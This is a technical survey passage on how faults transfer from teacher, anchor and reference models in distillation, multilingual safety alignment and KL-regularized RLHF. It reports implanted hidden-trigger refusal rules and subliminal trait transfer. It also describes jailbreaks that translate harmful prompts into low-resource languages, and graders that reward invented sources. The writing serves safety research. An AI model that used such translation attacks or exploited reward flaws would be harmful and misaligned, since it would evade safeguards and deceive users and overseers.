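A student may acquire a trait that is similar, but not identical, to its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from a list of 30, then measured how much more likely the student had become to give each of the 30 as an answer. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and training condition, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

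The teacher's own trait still gained most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Gains were also concentrated among related traits, such as shades of the same colour, in all 30 training conditions. With a teacher that favoured vermilion, the student's log-probabilities for four shades of red rose together early in training and then diverged. By the end, the log-probability was higher than in a control student by 10.89 nats for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and 0.16 for "vermilion" itself.

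A test for the teacher's exact fault can miss an imported error. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B when they counted mentions of the teacher's favourite animal, whereas Zhao and Zhong found clear groups of related traits in the same model. Zhao and Zhong's measure can also detect changes too small to affect the student's usual answer, which may explain part of the difference. They used rank-8 LoRA and simple preferences, so their results do not show how a harmful trait would change.

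### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

A student model can share a behaviour with its teacher without having inherited it. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) implanted a hidden rule in teachers from three model families that made them refuse any request containing a certain string of characters. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student, training all of the student's weights. This was not subliminal learning, because the string appeared in 5% of the training prompts and the teacher and student did not share a base model.

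Some students failed to learn the rule, and others applied it to more strings than their teachers did. Some followed the rule more precisely than their teachers, which had refused almost any request with an unfamiliar ending. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. In the Llama and Gemma families, these students learned one version of the rule almost as well as the distilled students, so most of that behaviour came from the data. The Qwen student, the smallest, learned it only with a teacher. Without the students trained this way, the behaviour would have seemed to come from the teacher in all three families.

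### Measuring the error in the models

Inspecting the training data cannot show how large a subliminal error will be, because the size also depends on the model being trained. The same lists of numbers can change one model's preferences and leave another's unchanged. Some methods can identify the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovers it from the data by optimising a prompt, and its own method infers it from changes in the student's weights. But even when a trait is correctly identified, its strength may vary between students, and some may not acquire it at all.

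The estimate therefore has to come from the teacher and the student, along with a control student trained the same way by a teacher that lacks the trait. The difference between the two students estimates the imported error. Dividing it by the difference between the two teachers gives the fraction that passed to the student, which serves as a sensitivity coefficient. In the number experiment with GPT-4.1, the student of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time and the controls did so less than 1% of the time, so the imported error was about nine percentage points.

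The original model is a poor substitute for the control. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can also change how often a model shows a trait. The fractions calculated above from the Llama results use the original model as the baseline, so they may include some of this effect. The same paper found that some traits became much more frequent during training and then less frequent again, so a measurement from one stage of training may not hold for the finished model.

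Repeating the training on the same data understates the uncertainty about transfer. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in transfer came from which sequences the teacher generated, and much less from randomness in the student's training. To estimate the uncertainty, developers would need to generate several datasets from the teacher and train at least one student on each.

Developers can also try to reduce how much of a teacher's traits the student picks up. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* added a KL penalty that kept the student close to its original model early in training, then relaxed the penalty. This substantially reduced the uptake of traits and kept much of the improvement on the intended task. It also gives the student a second anchor, so developers would need to measure the original model's errors as well as the teacher's.

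## Anchoring other languages to English

English is the usual anchor for other languages partly because most safety data are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili may have only machine-translated examples in that language, but they often have a model that already refuses most such requests in English.

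Safeguards can be much weaker in other languages than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little training text. The share that got past one widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. But English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 combinations of model and sampling settings in ten languages, and 22 of the combinations failed most often in English. For the Grok models, harmful requests succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Anchoring Bengali to English in those models would copy the worse behaviour.

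### Matching the reward gap

For a harmful prompt x with a safe reply s and an unsafe reply u, *MPO* defines the reward gap as

RG = log π(s|x)/|s| − log π(u|x)/|u|

where |s| and |u| are the lengths of the replies in tokens. On 100 harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English, where 9% of the requests succeeded, and 0.05 in Swahili, where 57% did.

The training data are 100 English prompts, each with the model's own refusal and a harmful reply, plus machine translations of all of them into six languages. For each pair the loss is

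(β · RG_t − RG_en)² + ‖h_en − h_ref‖²

RG_t is the gap in the target language t under the model in training, and RG_en is the English gap under a frozen copy. Here β rescales the target gap and is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty. The second term holds English in place while the other languages change, by keeping the model's internal activations at the last token of the English prompt, h_en, close to those of the frozen copy, h_ref.

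The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into other languages. The attack success rate is the share of requests that don't get a proper refusal, and *MPO* counts irrelevant replies as successful attacks. Llama's average rate over six languages fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. DPO on the same data lowered it to 14.7%, and the best of the other methods lowered it to 11.5%. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, anchored to Chinese, improved only from 37.6% to 30.3%, largely because it often gave irrelevant replies in Swahili and Bengali. Removing the second term lowered Llama's rate further, to 4.9%, but its average score for general conversation dropped from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

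### What happens to an error in the English gap

The first term of the loss is zero when RG_t = RG_en/β. Write the English gap as the right gap G plus an error e. Then

RG_t = G/β + e/β

The sensitivity coefficient on the English error is therefore 1/β for every target language. *MPO* used a β of 1 for Llama, which copies the full error, and 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen, which copies two thirds of it. The larger β doesn't protect the other languages, because it shrinks the correct part of the gap by the same factor. Suppose the right gap for some prompt is 1.2 and the English gap is only 0.6. With a β of 1, the model learns a gap of 0.6 in the other languages. With a β of 1.5, it learns a gap of 0.4, which is further from the right value. If the English gap is negative, so that it favors the wrong reply, the model learns a negative gap in every other language too, for any positive β.

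The squared difference also pulls down a language that was doing better than English. If Korean starts with a gap of 1.0 on that prompt and β is 1, training lowers it to 0.6. *MPO* states in its appendix that training preserves or enlarges the gap in this case, but the derivative of the loss is positive there, so gradient descent reduces it. The loss does not refer to the target behaviour, and its second term discourages changes in English, so the loss does not push the English error down.

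In practice, training did not copy the English model's behavior exactly. Llama's attack success rate in English fell from 14.6% to 2.2%, although the second term was meant to keep English unchanged. The Chinese rate reached 1.0%, far below the original English rate. The English gaps were probably right for most of the 100 training prompts, and learning them seems to have strengthened refusals in general.

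The best evidence that an anchor's faults pass to other languages comes from runs that used a language other than English as the anchor. The table gives Llama's attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Anchor | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.6% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| English | 2.2% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
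| Arabic | 7.0% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 46.4% | 17.0% |
| Swahili | 20.6% | 26.4% | 54.0% | 81.9% | 44.5% |
| Bengali | 35.6% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 84.4% | 58.2% |

Anchoring to Bengali more than doubled the failure rate in English and tripled it in Arabic. The resulting average failure rate of 58.2% is higher than Bengali's own rate before training, so training added transfer errors to those copied from Bengali. Anchoring to Arabic nearly halved the average failure rate and made only Swahili worse, although *MPO* describes the Arabic anchor as ineffective.

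### Self-distillation across languages

A model can also act as its own teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the student a harmful query only in a language such as Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the query in English and an instruction to reason in English before replying in Bengali. Training minimises KL(student ‖ teacher) token by token, so it needs translated queries but no example replies.

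Qin and colleagues trained on queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested ten languages. When the student wrote the replies, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, compared with 11.8% for *MPO*. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen-3-8B did much worse in Swahili, where its best result was 63.8%, down from 94.9%, though 57.1 points of that were invalid replies and only 6.7 were unsafe.

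A student that matched the teacher perfectly would copy any mistake in the English reasoning. The method also weights each token by the teacher's confidence multiplied by the student's disagreement. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81 before normalisation. If the student already gives it 0.9, the weight is 0.09. Training therefore puts the most weight on tokens where the teacher is confident in English and the student disagrees in the other language, which helps if the teacher is right but does the most damage if it is confidently wrong.

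Ambiguous refusals from a teacher model can also make the models trained on them less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes an experiment that distilled refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini into multilingual models. The ambiguous refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points until the researchers filtered them out.

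### Tuning neurons that languages share

Some researchers identify safety neurons, which respond more to harmful inputs than to harmless ones, and train only those that English shares with other languages. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, did this in three models that read both text and images, tuning about 0.03% of the parameters on English data alone. For requests whose danger lay mainly in the text, average attack success across six languages fell from 26.8% to 5.7% for Gemma, from 14.7% to 2.8% for Llama and from 18.4% to 5.9% for Qwen. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also defines shared neurons by their overlap with English, and trains only the English safety neurons.

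These definitions exclude a neuron that responds to harm in Japanese and Chinese but not in English. Shi and colleagues found that such neurons provide some protection: switching off the safety neurons not shared with English raised attack success on text from 19.6% to 26.4%. Switching off the shared ones raised it to 51.0%. Their method strengthens only the shared neurons.

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) edit the weights directly so that harmful queries in a low-resource language produce the same activations as they do in English. They found that low-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with other languages, which limits how much English-only tuning can help them.

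*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and safe English prompts also appeared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of that difference, and several figures were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. These figures describe internal states, so they don't measure how often the models would refuse. If they do reflect behaviour, English training would transfer little protection and few mistakes to most of these languages.

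### English mistakes, mistranslations and local harms

An error in a language anchored to English may have come from English. The usual comparisons between languages are poor at finding such errors. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimate how hard each prompt is in English and then how far another language departs from that. This method counts a mistake shared by all the languages as part of the prompt's basic difficulty, so the mistake doesn't show up as a difference between them.

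Translation adds its own errors. *MPO* applies the English gap to a translated prompt even if the translation changes the prompt's meaning. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, training teaches the model to refuse it as firmly as it refuses the original in English. Even careful translation leaves problems, such as English names in otherwise foreign text, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists among the limits of safety testing. The average effect may be small, since Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how individual prompts fared across languages, though severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

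Other harms exist only in the target culture. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud built around jeonse, the large lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay. Translating English prompts would not reveal this harm, so there is no English gap to copy, and the model has to generalise from other kinds of fraud. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) mentions whole categories of risk in Chinese safety research that English benchmarks lack. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that recommended toxic local products as safe to people writing in Hausa.

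A model's behaviour in English can also be right for English-speaking countries and wrong elsewhere. Suggesting red ink for name tags is harmless in the United States but breaks a taboo in South Korea, so copying the English behaviour perfectly would be an error in Korean. *MPO* defends anchoring on the ground that safety guidelines are universal. That is reasonable for a request to build a bomb, but not for cases like this one. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model handles these cases well either, since Choi and colleagues found that models that resist attacks well are not always good at detecting local taboos.

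Reasoning in English may also lose local knowledge. *CulturALL* (2026) reports 36.40% accuracy on culture-specific tasks with prompts translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the originals. The teacher in self-distillation sees both the original and the translated prompt, which may reduce this loss.

### Ten languages that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose parents ask whether a traditional eye cosmetic that contains lead is safe for a baby. A good assistant would warn them in at least 95% of its replies. In English the model does so only 20% of the time, because its English safety data include nothing about the product. Developers then anchor nine other languages to English, and the warning rate in each ends up within two percentage points of the English rate.

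| Language | Replies with a warning | Language | Replies with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | Swahili | 18% |
| Hausa | 19% | Urdu | 21% |
| Hindi | 21% | Thai | 20% |
| Arabic | 20% | Korean | 19% |
| Bengali | 22% | French | 20% |

The mean is 20.0% and the standard deviation is 1.2 points. If the ten results were independent, the standard uncertainty of the mean would be about 0.4 points, yet the mean is at least 75 points too low. Adding ten more languages anchored in the same way would reduce the calculated uncertainty to under 0.3 points but would not reduce the error. The results agree because the languages share an anchor, just as weighings that use the same mass standard share its error. Agreement would be much better evidence if the behaviour in each language had been learned from that language's own speakers.

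Anchoring can remove the evidence of a fault. If the model had warned Hausa-speaking parents 60% of the time before training, the difference from English would have shown that at least one language was wrong. Training lowers the Hausa rate to 19%, the same as English. A paediatrician who then read ten Hausa replies would expect nine or ten warnings and find about two, so this check is far more informative than comparing all ten languages with one another.

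Automatic checks may not replace the paediatrician, because many also depend on English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, now cover as many as 119 languages but rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. Krasnodębska and colleagues used one of these models, PolyGuard, as a judge. In the *MPO* tests, GPT-4o translated every reply into English before judging it. Such checks can detect bomb-making instructions in any language they cover, but they are less likely to flag the eye cosmetic if English safety data never mention it.

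### When anchoring is still the better choice

The error imported from English may still be smaller than the error it replaces. Krasnodębska and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama-3.1-8B, then used DPO to retrain 12 copies, each on 2,889 preference pairs in a different European language. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, the copy trained on English refused harmful requests more reliably than the copy trained on the language itself. The table shows attack success rates for some of these languages.

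| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| French | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The English-trained model often replied in the wrong language, however, so some of its refusals may have been useless to the person asking. Results also differed for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where attacks in six lower-resource languages succeeded 9.1% of the time after training on English alone and 0.8% after training on all 12 languages. The 12-language run had 12 times as much data, which may account for part of the difference.

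If a language has almost no data, the gain from anchoring can outweigh considerable cultural error. In the *MPO* experiment, Llama's failure rate in Swahili fell by 27 percentage points. Suppose three in ten harmful requests from Swahili speakers concern local harms, and anchoring makes the model worse at handling those. If all failures count equally, the failure rate on local harms would have to rise by 63 points to cancel a 27-point drop on the other seven requests.

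The argument for anchoring to English weakens as data from a language's own speakers accumulate. Suppose those speakers are evenly divided on whether a reply is acceptable, and the estimate taken from English is off by ten percentage points. A survey of 25 speakers has a standard error of ten points, so the English estimate is typically more accurate than a smaller survey and less accurate than a larger one.

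A convincing test of anchoring would need prompts written and judged by native speakers. Some should have English counterparts, some should concern local harms, and some should be harmless requests that an English-trained model might refuse. Developers would give them to three versions of one model: one with no further training, one anchored to English, and one trained on whatever native data exist. Anchoring would be justified if the anchored version made fewer errors than the other two, weighted by how much each error matters to the language's speakers. *XL-SafetyBench* has suitable harmful prompts for ten countries, but most of their languages are well resourced. It does not cover Twi, Hausa or Amharic, where the case for anchoring should be strongest.

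## Several reference models, and references that change during training

Developers can rely less on a single reference model by penalising divergence from several, or by replacing the reference with the current policy as training proceeds. Using several references reduces the error the policy inherits only to the extent that the references' errors differ. Replacing the reference leaves the first reference's error in the policy and makes the result more sensitive to errors in the reward.

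### A weighted average of log-odds

With K references π_1 to π_K, and weights α_i that add up to one, the training goal for a prompt becomes

maximise E[r(y)] − β · Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

Each KL term is the average of log π(y) − log π_i(y) over the policy's replies. Because the weights add up to one, the references enter the penalty only through Σ α_i log π_i(y), the logarithm of their weighted geometric mean. Apart from a constant, the penalty is therefore the same as for one reference proportional to that mean, and the formula for a single reference gives the optimum:

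π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^α_1 · … · π_K(y)^α_K · exp(r(y)/β)

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derived this exact solution. Earlier work by Le and colleagues had only an approximation, which used a weighted harmonic mean. For a bad reply b and a good reply g, the optimum implies

log[π*(b)/π*(g)] = Σ α_i log[π_i(b)/π_i(g)] − Δ/β

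An error in one reference's log-odds shifts the policy's log-odds by that error multiplied by the reference's weight. Suppose one reference invents sources in 1% of its replies and another does so in 0.1%, the target rate. If the two have equal weights and the grader cannot recognise invented sources, the error in the policy's log-odds is 1.16, half the 2.31 it would be with the first reference alone. The policy then invents a source in 0.32% of its replies, so its odds of doing so are 3.2 times too high instead of ten times.

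The formula compares single replies, but for a whole group, such as all replies with an invented source, the overlap between references also matters. If two references give the same honest replies but invent entirely different sources, each invented source is very unlikely under one of them. The geometric mean then nearly eliminates all the invented sources, even if both references invent sources equally often. This doesn't happen if the references invent the same sources.

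### Forward KL mixes the references instead

If the penalty uses forward KL, KL(π_i ‖ π), the references combine into an ordinary weighted average of their probabilities. The reward then adjusts this average as it would a single reference. The table assumes equal weights and two possible replies with the same reward.

| Probability of one reply under each reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
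| 1% in one, 0.1% in another | 0.32% | 0.55% |
| 10% in one, 0.1% in nine | 0.16% | 1.09% |
| 50% in one, one in a billion in nine | 8 in a billion | 5% |
| Zero in one, 50% in nine | Zero | 45% |
| One in a billion in one, 50% in nine | 11% | 45% |

Under reverse KL, if even one reference assigns a reply zero probability, the policy never gives that reply, whatever its reward. Forward KL keeps every reply that at least one reference can give. Reverse KL is therefore better at suppressing a rare fault that only one reference has, while forward KL is better at preserving a good answer that only one reference can give. The exclusion under reverse KL is much weaker in practice than in theory, because references rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. In the last row, one reference assigns the reply a probability close to zero, yet the policy still gives it 11% of the time.

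Aminian and colleagues also calculate how much reward a policy can lose when developers estimate the reward from n preference pairs. They assume that rewards lie between zero and a maximum R, and that developers choose the reward model from a finite set. They also assume coverage, meaning that no policy close to the combined reference makes any reply more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. Under reverse KL, the loss in penalised reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the loss in plain reward in proportion to 1/√n. Under forward KL, both losses shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss in plain reward does so only if β falls in proportion to 1/n.

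The 1/n bound contains the factor e^(4R), which is nearly half a billion when R is 5, so it is loose for datasets of realistic size. It also compares two policies with the same references, one trained on the estimated reward and one on the true reward. Both policies inherit the references' errors, so the bound does not limit how much error comes from the references.

### How independent real references are

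If the references' log-odds errors are independent and equally uncertain, averaging K of them with equal weights divides the standard uncertainty by √K. Errors common to all the references do not shrink. In between, if each error has standard uncertainty u and any two have correlation ρ, the squared uncertainty of the average is

u² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

| Number of references | No correlation | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.65 |
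|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 u | 1.00 u | 1.00 u |
| 2 | 0.71 u | 0.81 u | 0.91 u |
| 5 | 0.45 u | 0.66 u | 0.85 u |
| 10 | 0.32 u | 0.61 u | 0.83 u |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.55 u | 0.81 u |

Models can share errors because they descend from the same pretrained model, learned from the same web pages or copied the same teacher model. According to Aminian and colleagues, Chegini and colleagues make one reference by averaging the weights of two separately fine-tuned models. If both began as the same pretrained model, this can average out random errors from fine-tuning but not errors from pretraining. Token-by-token penalties are also simplest to calculate when all the references use the same tokenizer, which favours models from one family.

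*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% expected by chance. In the first set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8, but typical pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

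More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, so developers who pick the best references may also be picking the ones most likely to share errors. Some of the agreement may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would also produce this kind of agreement.

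Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the departures from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors.

Both figures probably overstate the dependence, because the models' errors are all measured against the same human rating or the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if half the events happen and neither is biased. The formula also requires the correlation between errors on the behaviour in question, such as inventing sources, and neither study measured that. Until someone does, dividing the uncertainty by √K is too optimistic.

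### What happens when the policy becomes the reference

In long training runs, the KL penalty can grow until it dominates the loss and the policy almost stops improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

Suppose training runs in stages with the same reward, each stage reaches its optimum, and the resulting policy becomes the next reference. The first two stages give

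π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

Every further stage multiplies by the same factor, so after n stages

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(n r(y)/β)

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives the same formula, in which the log-odds of a bad reply after n stages are those of the first reference minus nΔ/β, where Δ is the reward gap. The coefficient on the first reference's error is still 1, but the coefficient on an error in the reward gap grows from 1/β to n/β. In this idealised case, five stages at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one stage at β = 0.1. The table starts from a reference that invents sources in 1% of its replies.

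| Stages | Coefficient on reward gap | Grader penalises invented sources by 1 | Grader cannot recognise them | Grader favours them by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.137% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0185% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00005% | 1% | 6.9% |

Resetting the reference helps correct a fault that lowers the reward, does nothing about one that doesn't affect the reward, and amplifies one that raises it. If developers trained a new reward model for each stage, with independent errors, the combined uncertainty after n stages would grow as √n/β instead of n/β. With five stages and β = 0.5, the factor would be about 4.5 instead of 10.

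### Drift in a chain of standards

A laboratory would face a similar problem if it used each mass standard to certify its replacement and then threw the old one away. Suppose the first standard is wrong by 10 mg and every comparison adds another 2 mg in the same direction. The fifth replacement is wrong by 20 mg, but it differs from the fourth by only 2 mg. Laboratories control this drift by recalibrating against a better standard from outside the chain. A reference reset has no outside check, because the new reference comes from the training it is supposed to restrain.

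Small steps can add up to a large change in a policy too. In the last column of the table, no stage moves the policy more than 0.005 nats from its current reference. After five stages, though, its KL divergence from the first reference is 0.077 nats, about 17 times the largest step. Measuring this total change requires keeping the first reference.

When a training stage misses its optimum, it adds transfer error, and the next stage uses the resulting policy as its reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that the policy still approaches the highest reward if each stage ends close enough to its own optimum. With five stages and a starting model that needs six attempts on average to produce a best reply, a KL divergence of about 0.00004 nats between each stage's result and its optimum is close enough. With ten stages, the condition is about five times stricter. Less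 accurate training may still work, but the proof does not cover it.

### Updating the reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO and calls it trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. A soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference's at every step. One of the paper's usual settings gives the policy a share of 0.6 in each blend, so the original reference's share falls to 1% after five steps, and the reference restrains only very recent changes.

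Updating the reference counteracts DPO's tendency to slow down on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In the earlier example with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, a hard update changes the reference margin to −1 and raises the pair's weight from 0.119 to 0.5. It also raises the weight of a mislabeled pair in this way, so label errors can build up over successive updates. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

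### Evidence for and against resets

In theory, resetting the reference can make training much faster. Each stage can use a strong penalty, so the model avoids losing the best replies early, as it can under a weak penalty, and the improvements add up across stages. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a case in which a basic algorithm needs exponentially more steps with a fixed reference than with resets. The proofs for complete algorithms mostly assume a simplified model with fixed internal features, and they concern the training reward, which may itself be wrong.

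In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether resets have any effect that a weaker penalty does not. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using one reward model, and used a stronger "gold" reward model to approximate the true reward. A model with resets at β = 0.3 earned roughly the same training reward as one with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, as the formula predicts for five stages, but the model with resets had a significantly higher gold score. Lowering β in steps while keeping the first reference gave only part of this improvement.

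They attribute the difference to what happens late in each stage, after the training reward has levelled off. The policy then settles where small changes to its weights affect the reward less, and the reward model is more accurate there. So n/β correctly describes how a fixed reward error grows, but in real training, resets may lead the policy to replies on which the error is smaller.

The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

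| Model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty, resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resetting the reference brought large gains in three of the four models trained with a KL penalty, but updating it made little difference to DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models (17.4% compared with 16.9%) and worse for the largest (49.2% compared with 52.8%). A method that penalises large gradients instead of using a KL penalty beat both for all three model sizes.

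Gorbatovski and colleagues report larger gains for TR-DPO. With the Llama-3-8B base model, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from DPO's 18.2% to 27.7%. However, they took the DPO figure from the *SimPO* paper, whose set-up they copied, so differences between the two teams' runs may explain some of the gain. Direct comparisons on Reddit summaries were mixed. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, hard updates won 49.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 41.0%, but with a 12-billion-parameter model they won 42.0% and lost 45.6%. In a separate test on conversations, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's replies higher than DPO's at the same KL divergence from the starting model, but TR-DPO's best results came at larger divergences.

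On balance, resets look useful for reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward model, but they require many more training steps. The evidence that resets help with DPO is weaker. These experiments measured overall quality, so they do not test whether a particular fault in the first reference persists.

Treatment of the reference varied in 2025 and 2026. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* lists DeepSeek's training procedures among those that reset it. Kimi K1.5 and K2 also reset the reference, measuring each round's changes against the policy from the previous round, while the methods A*-PO and SPO kept it fixed. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. To calculate n/β for a released model, an outsider would need to know the number of resets, the value of β and whether the reward changed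 between stages.

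## What a limit on divergence guarantees when the anchor is wrong

Keeping a policy close to an anchor limits how much more often it can do harm than the anchor does. A cap on the ratio of their probabilities keeps rare harms fairly rare, but a cap on the KL divergence lets some of them become common. Both limits are relative to the anchor's own rate of harm. A policy can stay close to an anchor model that imitates people the developers trust and still do things those people would never do.

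### Capping the ratio of probabilities

Suppose no reply is more than M times as likely under the policy as under the anchor. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful replies gives

π(harm) ≤ M · π_ref(harm)

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this bound to limit copying. The anchor is a model that never saw a given copyrighted work, so it would reproduce the work only by an extraordinary coincidence, and the bound keeps the trained model's chance of doing so low too. The same bound applies to every harm, including harms nobody has thought of.

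If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β makes no reply more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model, where M is at most exp(R/β). The policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reply's reward and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's replies. The numerator is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1 because no reward is negative.

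With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap M is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A harm that occurs in one in a million of the reference's replies could then occur in about 2.2% of the trained model's replies. This worst case occurs when the grader gives harmful replies a reward of 1 and all others 0. At β = 1 the cap is only 2.7, but at β = 0.01 it has 44 digits and guarantees nothing. The cap also applies only to the exact optimum, and transfer error in real training can break it.

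### What a KL limit allows

Developers often know only the average KL divergence between policy and anchor. To see what this implies for a harm, sort all replies into harmful and harmless. Merging replies into groups never increases the KL divergence, so if the harm has probability p under the anchor and q under the policy, a limit of K nats means that

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

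If p is one in a million and K is 0.1, the rate of harm can reach about 1.2%. At q = 0.0119, the first term is 0.0119 × log(11,900), or 0.112, and the second is −0.012, so they add up to 0.1, the value of K. The table gives the highest possible rate for other cases.

| KL limit | Anchor's rate 1 in 100 | Anchor's rate 1 in a million | Anchor's rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
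| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, cutting the anchor's rate of harmful replies from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the ceiling on the policy's rate by far less than a factor of a thousand. A reply that has become 10,000 times as likely adds 9.2 nats when it occurs, but the KL divergence is an average over the policy's replies. If that reply occurs once in a hundred, it adds only about 0.09 nats to the average. A policy reaches the ceiling only if the reward pushes it towards the harm, but the KL limit alone doesn't rule that out.

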